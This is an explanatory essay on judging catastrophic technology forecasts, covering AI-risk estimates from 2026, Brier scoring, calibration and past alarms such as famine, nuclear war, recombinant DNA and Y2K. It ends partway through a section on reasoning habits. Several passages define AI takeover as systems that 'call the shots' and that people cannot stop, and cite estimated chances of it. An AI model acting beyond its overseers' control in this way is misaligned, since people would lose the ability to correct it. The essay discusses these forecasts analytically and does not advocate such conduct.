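# Why catastrophic forecasts about technology recur, and how far audits, calibration and better communication can correct them

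## What a catastrophic forecast claims and how it can be judged

A catastrophic forecast is a public claim that a technology will cause, or has some stated chance of causing, mass death, social collapse or human extinction. People have made such claims about poison gas, nuclear weapons and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI), and what many of the older ones predicted did not happen. The political scientist John Mueller (2026) collects several in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, including a 1979 forecast by Hans Morgenthau, a scholar of international relations, that a nuclear world war was coming and that nothing could prevent it.

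Some catastrophic forecasts about technology have come true, and others, called averted forecasts, failed because people acted on them in time. Researchers have tried to explain why such forecasts recur and have proposed ways to tell the good ones from the bad, such as auditing old forecasts or requiring forecasters to state probabilities and be scored on them. This work depends on knowing what the forecaster claimed, which is often hard to determine.

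### Kinds of forecast

A prediction with a date is the easiest kind to check, because by that date the event has either happened or it hasn't. Morgenthau gave no date when he wrote that the international system was too unstable "to survive for long", so a defender can always say the collapse is still a few years away.

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event, ideally with a deadline. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. That statement has no deadline, so no number of years without such a catastrophe would settle whether one will happen.

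A conditional warning is about what will happen if people take some step. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. The institute expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans in all capacities) with anything like today's understanding or methods. The warning remains untested if nobody builds superintelligence, or if somebody builds it with much better methods. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) marked the first anniversary of the book of that name. Humanity's survival up to then was no evidence against the book, because nobody had yet met its condition.

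The last type of forecast is the illustrative scenario, such as *AI 2027*, a detailed story of AI development with two endings. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described it as "one of many possible futures" but also said that they aimed for predictive accuracy, which makes it hard to classify. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, while their median dates were somewhat later. Grading the scenario as a flat prediction for 2027 would therefore misrepresent what they believed, but parts of it can still be graded. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its figures for 2025 with events and found progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

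That grade covers only what AI systems can do. A capability forecast is about what a technology will be able to do by some date, and a harm forecast is about the damage it will cause. A technology may arrive on schedule and hurt nobody. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November 2026 that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027. Its arrival that year would make the capability forecast correct but would not settle whether the AI will kill anyone.

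Forecasters often give both kinds of forecast together. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and sits on the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel two figures (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). One was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. The other was a risk of AI takeover "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the same year. The 30% obtained by dividing the second figure by the first is not his estimate of the chance that superintelligence would take over, because only the first figure assumes no slowdown. For developers moving at full speed, he put the takeover risk at "significantly more" than 10%.

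### Three statements from autumn 2026

Three AI safety researchers made forecasts of harm within about two months of each other in 2026, and newspapers and websites widely repeated all three. Christiano gave his in a public lecture in Toronto. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, posted theirs on X. The table lists what an auditor would have to record for each forecast.

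| | Christiano | Shlegeris | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 or 10 November 2026 | 10 or 11 November 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| Event | AI systems "call the shots" and people cannot stop them | AI misalignment prevents "you" from living normally | AI kills all humans |
| Deadline | November 2029 | November 2027 | September 2036 |
| Stated chance | "high"; "something like a coin flip" at the fastest pace | "maybe 20%" | ">10%" |
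| Condition | none for "high"; the fastest possible development for the coin flip | none stated | none stated |

Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, dates Christiano's lecture to the Monday, while Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, dates it to the Tuesday. A day hardly matters over three years, but the wording of the forecast does. In Wells's transcript, Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which someone trying to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require deaths, so a takeover that killed nobody would still make the forecast true.

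"High risk" has no number, and Christiano conceded that it was hard to say what it meant. An auditor could look for a number in his statement from two months earlier. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, estimated the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and called these figures a way of stating subjective beliefs, with no precise model behind them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that recent results, including hundreds of AI findings in mathematics, had changed his view, so his estimate probably rose between September and November. We can't tell by how much, because "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" gives only an order of magnitude. It would fit even an unchanged estimate of 4%, which is closer in ratio to 10% than to 1%.

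Shlegeris's forecast covers far more than extinction. *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes his sentence in full. It includes a reader who is "dead or enslaved" and also one whose life has been upended by "collateral damage", for example from a released bioweapon or a major war. The cause has to be misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend. If a war broke out in 2027 with AI somewhere in the chain of causes, people could argue for years about whether the forecast had come true. Forecasters avoid such disputes by agreeing in advance on a resolution rule, a test for deciding whether a forecast was true or false, but none of these three statements came with one.

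Two articles soon attributed the 20% figure to the wrong person. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, cited Dellinger's article but presented Shlegeris's sentence as part of Christiano's lecture. A day later, 24 Канал's *Член ради директорів OpenAI каже, що вже за рік ми можемо опинитися* (2026) repeated the mistake for Ukrainian readers. An auditor who relied on these articles would attribute to Christiano a forecast he never made.

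Hubinger's claim is the simplest of the three, and reporters garbled it too. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and written that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger agreed and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the "more than". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reproduces the post but gives a plain 10% in the headline, and opens the article with a condition, "without proper safeguards", that Hubinger did not state. The headline of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, appears to combine Coxon's resignation with Hubinger's ten years. Omitting "more than" changes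 the claim, because Hubinger's wording is consistent with a belief of 11% or of 60%.

### Scoring a probability

An auditor who has a forecast's exact words, deadline and stated probability can score it, usually with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible.

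| Forecast | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

If the event does not happen in the year Shlegeris's forecast covers, he scores 0.04, and a sceptic who said 1% does better by about 0.04. If it does happen, the sceptic does worse by 0.34. One catastrophe therefore erases the lead that the sceptic would gain from eight such forecasts in years without one.

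The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance of the event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* can expect an average score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so either exaggerating or understating a danger worsens the expected score. Statisticians call any rule with this property a proper scoring rule. By the same formula, an alarmed forecaster who says 20% will do better on average than a sceptic who says 1% whenever the true chance is above 10.5%.

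A single score depends heavily on luck, so auditors also look at calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Calibration can only be judged over a long record, and it is hard to determine how long that record must be. The three AI statements do not count as three separate trials, because all of them depend largely on how the same few companies' systems behave. If AI kills all humans, nobody will be left to give Hubinger the better score, so the only result that can enter his record for this forecast is the one that counts against him.

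### When a failed alarm is not an error

If a forecaster correctly gives each of twenty unrelated disasters a 5% chance, the probability that none of them happens is 0.95^20, or about 36%. So more than a third of the time, a forecaster whose probabilities were all correct would seem to have raised twenty false alarms. If twenty people correctly give the same disaster a 5% chance, there is a 95% chance that all of them will seem to have raised a false alarm.

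It can be reasonable to act on a warning that turns out to be a false alarm, meaning that the harm would not have occurred even without the precaution. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and reliably averts a loss of $50. If the chance of the loss is *p*, doing nothing costs 50*p* dollars on average, so the precaution is worth buying whenever *p* is above 2%. At exactly 2%, someone who heeds fifty warnings spends $50 and, on average, averts one loss of $50, so they break even despite forty-nine false alarms. At 4%, an average of forty-eight warnings are still false alarms, but the same $50 averts losses of $100.

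The threshold is sensitive to the inputs. If a precaution works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 4%. Precautions against AI risk are also expensive. Christiano wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security. Constantin reports that he told Patel's listeners this would take months, possibly as long as a year. At Christiano's figure of 10%, a fully effective halt would be worth up to a tenth of the loss it prevents, and at September's 4%, up to a twenty-fifth.

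When the possible loss is extinction, the probability threshold for acting falls almost to zero. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives the argument in its simplest form: if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, so surely they should try. The multiplication is correct, but nobody can measure a reduction of 0.1% in a probability on which informed people already differ by tens of percentage points. The same reasoning would also support acting on almost any warning of extinction, including a baseless one. The threshold explains why a false alarm can be justified, but it doesn't help readers decide whether the probability behind a particular alarm is credible.

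In September 2026, Mueller complained that today's AI alarmists are "more cagey" than Morgenthau, who made a flat prediction and lost credibility as the years passed. Mueller argues that forecasters who give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade avoid that risk, because if humanity survives the decade, they can say they were 90 percent right.

This is wrong as a matter of scoring, because a 10% forecast of something that does not happen is not scored as 90 percent right. It receives a penalty of 0.01, a hundred times the 0.0001 for a 1% forecast. But both penalties are tiny, and Mueller is right that a decade without a catastrophe would prove little. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. A reader who is sure that one of them has the true figure, and who starts out thinking each equally likely to be right,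 should still give the forecaster a 47% chance of being right after ten years without a catastrophe. If a catastrophe did happen, a sceptic who had said 1% could likewise defend that forecast by pointing out that one-in-a-hundred events do occur.

Short deadlines make low-probability forecasts easier to check. If Shlegeris repeated his 20% forecast every November, and 20% were right each time, ten years in a row without the predicted disaster would have only an 11% chance, and readers could fairly begin to doubt him. Hubinger's single ten-year window allows no such check before 2036. A careful forecaster of rare disasters and someone who predicts them out of habit will also have much the same record, a series of warnings that mostly came to nothing, so readers need other evidence to tell them apart.

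## Case histories of alarming forecasts and what became of them

Old forecasts can supply some of that evidence, but only if the reader knows why they failed. Some were false alarms, and in other cases the harm was averted. A forecast can also be premature, if the harm is still coming but later than predicted, or undecided, if the record doesn't show which of these happened.

### Famine and resource collapse

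Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any crash programme, and that the world death rate was bound to rise. His reasoning went back to Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow food. The world's population of 3.5 billion was growing by about 2% a year, fast enough to double in 35 years, and Ehrlich did not think farmers could keep up. *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* notes that new crops and farming methods had already forestalled Malthus's catastrophe in the 19th century.

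Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia did kill people that decade, but the toll was in the millions, and the world death rate fell. Plant breeders had greatly raised yields of wheat and rice, but their work began before the book came out. Norman Borlaug started breeding wheat in Mexico in 1944, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of the new seed in 1966. Earlier warnings of the same kind may deserve some credit. John Perkins argues in *Geopolitics and the Green Revolution* (1997) that Americans funded wheat breeding partly because they feared that hungry, crowded countries would become unstable. Ehrlich's forecast was false either way, because he had said that no crash programme could prevent the famines.

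Forty years later Ehrlich partly conceded this, saying in Publishers Weekly's *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich* that advances in agriculture had been "more successful than we expected". Yet in *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) called the original book's basic message even more important than it had been in 1968. That treats the forecast as premature rather than wrong, which is hard to accept because it specified the decade.

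People still argue about Ehrlich, who died in March 2026. That November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected to the quotation marks and to the tribute's omission of forced sterilisation, which Ehrlich had wanted the United States to support in India. The Indian government sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, sometimes requiring the operation for a ration card. India had run a family planning programme since 1952, so Ehrlich's share of the blame is hard to measure. But a false alarm can clearly do much more harm than an unneeded precaution would.

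A stranger population forecast expired in the same month. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, recalls the work of Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois. They had fitted a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. As *t* approaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the denominator shrinks to zero and the predicted population becomes infinite. For 1990 the formula gives 5.0 billion people, and the real figure was 5.3 billion, so for thirty years the population matched or exceeded the prediction. For the start of 2026 it gives 205 billion, about 25 times the real figure. Birth rates had fallen, and the formula's good fit over thirty years was no evidence that it would continue to fit.

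*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is hard to judge for the same reason. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. Their forecast was conditional. If humanity pursued growth without regard for environmental costs, then food, living standards and eventually population would decline sharply within the 21st century, according to the summary in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021).

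*The Limits to Growth* based its warning on World3, a computer model in which population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another. In the model's standard run, which assumes that 20th-century habits continue, industry first uses up the ores and fuels that are easy to reach. Extracting the rest takes more and more capital, until too little is left to replace worn-out machinery. Industrial output falls, farms lose the fertiliser and fuel they rely on, food runs short, and the population falls some years later.

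Many critics remember a different claim, that the world would run out of raw materials before 2000. The book included a table in which known reserves of gold would last 9 years and those of petroleum 20 if consumption kept growing exponentially. The table also showed how long five times those reserves would last, and people did find more. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a sceptical magazine essay from April 2026, counts the book among the failed prophecies because food, metals and fossil fuels are far more abundant now than in 1972. That abundance is good evidence against early exhaustion but weaker evidence against the standard run, in which output also keeps rising until shortly before the decline.

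Supporters of the model point to its close match with the data. Graham Turner found that the data most closely matched a scenario that ended in collapse. In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington compared four scenarios with later figures. Growth stopped within a decade or so in the two that fitted best, but only one of them ended in collapse, and the differences between scenarios were often small. In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2024), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted the model's inputs to fit the data better and still got a collapse in the coming decade, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later. These studies don't test the forecast of collapse itself, just as the population figures for 1990 didn't test von Foerster's doomsday.

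The forecast can soon be tested, though. A commentary on the website Resilience places the forecast decline in industrial output in the mid-2020s and the decline in population in the mid-2030s. Until then the forecast is undecided. *Beyond the Limits* (1992), by three of the book's four authors, argued that humanity had already overshot some of the planet's limits.

### Nuclear war and nuclear terrorism

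Morgenthau's 1979 forecast of an unavoidable nuclear world war rested on a general theory of international politics, in which states compete for power with no authority above them. He thought such a system too unstable to last "for long" once states had nuclear weapons. He died in 1980, before the forecast had clearly failed. The British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow had made a more precise forecast in 1960, calling it a certainty that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. Snow's forecast was plainly false by 1970, and after 47 years Morgenthau's is false on any ordinary reading of "for long".

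The danger may still have been real. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in each year since 1979, the world would have had a 62% chance of getting through all 47 years without one. At 3% a year the chance would have been 24%, and at 10% less than 1%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against Morgenthau's near-certainty but hardly any evidence against an annual risk of 1%, which most people would still find frightening.

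Historians disagree about what kept the peace. Mueller argues that leaders who remembered the Second World War had no wish to repeat it and that nuclear weapons made little difference. If he is right, the alarm was false. Others think fear of the weapons restrained those leaders, so the warnings helped to avert the war. A third group stresses luck and points to near misses, but these are also disputed. In 1990 a US presidential advisory board concluded that Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise, might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack.

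After the attacks of 11 September 2001, attention turned to terrorists. In 2005 Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, published a survey of 85 security specialists. On average they gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and most thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry it out. They put the chance of a major biological attack at about 33%, a chemical one at about 30% and a radiological one (a "dirty bomb") at about 40%. They reasoned that terrorists wanted such weapons and that much of the material was poorly guarded.

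By 2015 nobody had carried out a nuclear, biological or radiological attack of that kind. But a sarin attack killed hundreds of people at Ghouta in Syria in 2013, and the United States and others blamed the Syrian government. If Ghouta counts as a major chemical attack, the specialists' average Brier score over the four questions is 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 a sceptic would have scored by answering 1% to everything. If it doesn't count, the sceptic's score is much better than theirs. The survey therefore belongs with the undecided cases, and citing only the 29% as a failed alarm leaves out the chemical attack forecast, which may have come true.

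Lugar used the results to argue for more spending on securing weapons and nuclear material, work he had promoted since 1991. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison wrote that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years was more likely than not "on the current path". In 2018 he published an article titled *Nuclear Terrorism: Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?* One decade without an attack isn't enough to tell, because good luck, effective precautions or a danger that was always small could each explain it.

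### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and putting genes from tumour-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. They said only that some of the resulting organisms might be dangerous. Others went further. Erwin Chargaff, whose chemical work had helped to reveal the structure of DNA, warned in 1976 of an irreversible attack on the biosphere.

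Researchers mostly worked with *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, so the worry was that a strain carrying a tumour virus's genes might escape from a laboratory, settle in people and spread before anyone noticed. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need tighter containment and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into formal guidelines in 1976.

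When researchers tested the mechanism, they found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* colonised the human gut poorly. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into such bacteria, exposed mice to them and found that the bacteria were a far less effective source of infection than the virus itself. The institutes began relaxing the rules in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Diabetics began using insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982. Nobody has traced an epidemic to this kind of research.

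The alarm about ordinary laboratory work was false, and, unusually, experiments showed this within about five years. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon said he regretted it. Berg continued to defend the moratorium, writing in 2008 that the experiments had done no known harm to public health and that the scientists' caution had won public trust. Historians disagree about why the rules changed. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), Susan Wright gives more weight to pressure from scientists and industry than to new evidence, and notes that the scientists at Asilomar had left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union did apply genetic engineering to germ weapons in the 1980s, so it is still unclear how dangerous deliberate misuse is.

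### The year 2000 bug

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits. After 31 December 1999 their software would treat "00" as 1900, with unpredictable effects on anything that compared dates, from pension payments to power stations. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, brought the problem to wide attention in September 1993 with an article called *Doomsday 2000*. As the date approached, others made much larger claims. Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, put the chance of a severe worldwide recession at 70%, and the American writer Gary North expected society to collapse.

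Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, about $100 billion in the United States alone by the Commerce Department's estimate. When the day came, very little happened, though some systems that people had missed or repaired badly did fail. The United States lost data from some of its spy satellites for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

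De Jager considered his warning a success and was saying by 1999 that programmers had averted the worst. The software engineer Martyn Thomas agrees in the lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). The economist John Quiggin disagrees. He points out in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that countries and small businesses that did little also had few problems, so fixing systems after they failed would often have been cheaper.

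That comparison is the best evidence available, but it is flawed because countries that spent little often had fewer old computers, and they also benefited when American and European suppliers corrected software sold around the world. The faults were real, and programmers probably averted the predicted technical failures by removing them, though perhaps at too high a price. The forecasts of social collapse were false, since the faults that remained caused local trouble that people fixed within days.

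### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Four famous cases can't show how often warnings are false. The nearest thing to a count is Hansen and Tickner's chapter "The precautionary principle and false alarms" (2013), in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, a series from the EU's European Environment Agency. The first volume (2001) contained only cases where authorities ignored early warnings. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. The agency included the chapter to fill that gap.

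Through a literature search and interviews with experts, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. Most came from a few books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later science had shown with at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. They took that phrase from the UN climate panel, which uses it to mean 67 to 95%. To judge each case, they looked first for reviews by international bodies, then for national ones, and read the journal literature themselves if there were neither.

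| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution against one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives have little in common. In 1976 a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus of 1918, and several theories of the time suggested that a pandemic was due. President Gerald Ford said "you ought to gamble on the side of caution" and set out to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, over a rare paralysing illness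 that was several times more common among them than among the unvaccinated.

The sweetener saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, but by a mechanism that appears not to operate in humans. American products containing it carried a warning from 1977 until scientists had worked this out. American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation for about twenty years, although reviews later found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the US agriculture department encouraged farmers to plant extra corn because it expected another outbreak of Southern corn leaf blight. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

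Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with misses. Their count supports a weaker conclusion, because their rule requires strong evidence that a hazard is harmless before an alarm counts as false. Scientists can seldom provide such evidence, so 32 cases that a different coder might have called false remain open. Some of the codings are also debatable. For example, Hansen and Tickner list the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, while the US Food and Drug Administration classes it as generally safe. They admit that such judgements are partly subjective, and other researchers have disputed the results in print.

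The review's definition of a false alarm is also poorly suited to judging forecasts, because it covers only cases where regulators acted needlessly. A scare that regulators ignored could not count, however baseless it was. The claim that a vaccine causes autism was a false alarm by any normal standard, but it is not among the review's four. If all 11 unregulated alarms were counted as false, which is too harsh on some of them, there would be 15 false alarms and 28 real risks, so about one in three alarms would be false.

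We could learn little about predictions of civilisational collapse from even a perfect count of this kind. Most of the 88 cases involve chemicals, foods, medicines or local pollution. These hazards harm some people and spare others, so researchers can compare the two groups, and regulators can lift a mistaken rule afterwards. Regulators also screen out many weak warnings before acting on any. Forecasts that civilisation will end have not been screened this way, and researchers have no unexposed civilisations to compare with exposed ones.

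### From past failures to the next forecast

Sceptics often argue that because earlier alarms proved false, the current one will too. The crudest form of this argument relies on a single example. The "coffeepocalypse" argument, which circulated online in 2024, held that people had once feared coffee, that coffee had turned out to be harmless, and that AI would therefore be harmless as well. One example shows only that some fears are groundless, which everyone already knew, and anyone who looks for such an example will find one. Coffee is also a poor example because the fears about it had some basis. Charles II tried to close England's coffee houses in 1675 because he thought they bred sedition, and in 1789 Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside a café, two days before the fall of the Bastille.

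People who fear AI make the same mistake in reverse when they treat one expert's wrong dismissal of a technology as evidence that superintelligence is more likely. They often cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called atomic power "moonshine" in 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

A long list of failed forecasts would be better evidence if it had been compiled fairly, but most lists include only alarms that look foolish in hindsight, and some include alarms that hardly anyone raised. The philosopher Neil Levy points out in *Dreaming of the End of the World* (2024) that almost no expert in the 1970s predicted an ice age, and that most scientific papers from that decade that took a position predicted warming. Railways also often appear on these lists, but the Victorian doctors who worried about them thought that the shaking might drive passengers mad,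 not that railways would end the world.

Palladium's list is more serious, and it shows how much a forecast's record depends on the way it is scored. The essay treats the fear of another great war in the 1920s and 1930s as a failed apocalypse because civilisation survived. But by its own estimate, the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, so those who had warned of mass death were right, even though those who had predicted the end of civilisation were wrong. The essay also lists toxic pollution, then explains that wealthy countries cleaned up their air and rivers by requiring filters, scrubbers and better landfills, and that industry replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Counting a forecast as a failure when people averted the harm penalises the warning for having worked.

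Telling an averted forecast from a false one requires evidence about what would have happened otherwise. That evidence sometimes comes from a place that took no precautions, as it did in part with Quiggin's unprepared countries, and sometimes from an experiment, like the one with the tumour virus. There is neither for nuclear war, so historians still argue about whether those forecasts were averted or false.

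The base rate also depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases from which it is taken. Of the 88 hazards, 28 were real, but no prediction of human extinction has come true. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate for an event that has never happened in *n* trials: the chance that it happens next time is 1/(*n* + 2). Leaving AI aside, Palladium describes about seven technological apocalypses since 1945 that have not arrived, which gives 1/9, or 11%. That figure is not reassuring, and it happens to be close to Hubinger's for AI.

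The rule favors alarmists because it starts by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Its answer also depends on how one counts apocalypses. If nuclear explosions, fallout and nuclear winter count as one, there are only five and the answer rises to 14%. If every sect that has named a date for the end of the world is included, it drops below 1%. The two sides disagree about which class AI belongs to, and the history does not settle the question.

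The sceptics' best reply is that the failed forecasts reveal a general bias towards alarm, which makes any warning worth less, whatever its subject. This avoids the problem because it doesn't require AI to resemble overpopulation or the millennium bug. Levy accepts the reply up to a point, since people enjoy apocalyptic stories and may believe them too easily. In a poll taken in May 2012, 8% of respondents around the world named that December as the end of the world, but few of them seem to have changed their plans. Levy therefore suggests looking at what forecasters do. Climate scientists who worry about the future or decide not to have children seem to mean what they say, and Levy thinks it is too early to judge the experts who fear AI.

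However, sincerity is a poor guide to accuracy. Ehrlich had a vasectomy after his only child was born, but he was still wrong about the famines. Levy's other test works better here, since relatively few experts shared Ehrlich's view.

The bias towards alarm may also not be a fixed human trait. According to Palladium, popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation began only after the First World War, and the Industrial Revolution had produced no comparable fear. If so, the bias belongs to a particular culture and period, and its strength today is hard to infer from earlier centuries. A fair measurement of it would also have to include the dangers that people underestimated, which are the subject of the European Environment Agency's first volume.

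Even so, suppose the bias is real. Say a new technology has a 1% chance of being catastrophic, and experts would sound the alarm over 90% of catastrophic technologies. If they also sound it over 10% of harmless ones, an alarm raises the probability of catastrophe to about 8%. If bias leads them to sound it over 60% of harmless ones, an alarm raises the probability only to about 1.5%. If they sound it equally often in both cases, the probability stays at 1%. A bias towards alarm can therefore make a warning worthless, but it can't push the estimated risk below the starting figure, which has to come from evidence about the technology itself.

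### The missing record of extinctions

No forecast of human extinction has ever come true, and none could have come true in any history that people are alive to read. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked out what this does to estimates of risk in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Suppose a certain type of catastrophe had a probability *P* of striking during some past period, and would have killed everyone with probability *Q*. Among histories that still contain observers, the share that include such a catastrophe is

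*P*(1 − *Q*) / (1 − *PQ*)

If *P* is 10% and *Q* is 90%, the share is 1.1%. Survivors who treated their own past as a fair sample would estimate the risk at about a ninth of its true value. As *Q* approaches 100%, the share falls to zero and the record becomes useless as a guide to *P*. The argument was developed mainly for natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions, but it applies equally to technologies.

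The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the historical record does not understate the risk of extinction just because only survivors can examine it. Humanity is more likely to be alive today in a world where extinction is unlikely than in one where it is likely. Its survival is therefore evidence of safety, and this can offset the effect of the catastrophes missing from the record. The disagreement is over whether people may treat their own existence as evidence or must take it for granted from the start.

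Whoever is right, the problem affects only disasters that would leave almost nobody alive. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, or the world's computers had failed in 2000, many people would have survived to record it. Sceptics can therefore use those failed forecasts as ordinary evidence, but they can't count humanity's survival of every predicted extinction in the same way without first resolving the dispute with Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom.

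## Reasoning habits in the published arguments

A failed forecast counts against the argument behind it only if that argument ruled out what actually happened. Authors who predict catastrophe often include a step that lets them keep their conclusion whatever happens. Six of these steps recur, and they are hard to object to because each also has a legitimate use. Authors who predict that all will be well have similar steps of their own.

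### Moving the date

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen on time, the forecaster can treat this as evidence against the date but not against the mechanism that was supposed to cause the disaster. Ehrlich did this in 2009, when he and his wife wrote that *The Population Bomb* had been "much too optimistic about the future".

Forecasters who miss a date can argue that timing is often harder to predict than the event itself. A geologist can be sure that a fault will slip without knowing the decade. Even so, a missed date should lower their confidence, and the surer they were of the date, the more it should fall. Suppose a forecaster thinks a mechanism has a 50% chance of being real and, if it is real, an 80% chance of causing disaster within ten years. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the mechanism is real should fall to 17%. If the 80% had been 20%, it should fall only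 to 44%.

Many people think a failed prediction strengthens belief instead, mostly because of a famous book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). In it, the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by posing as believers.

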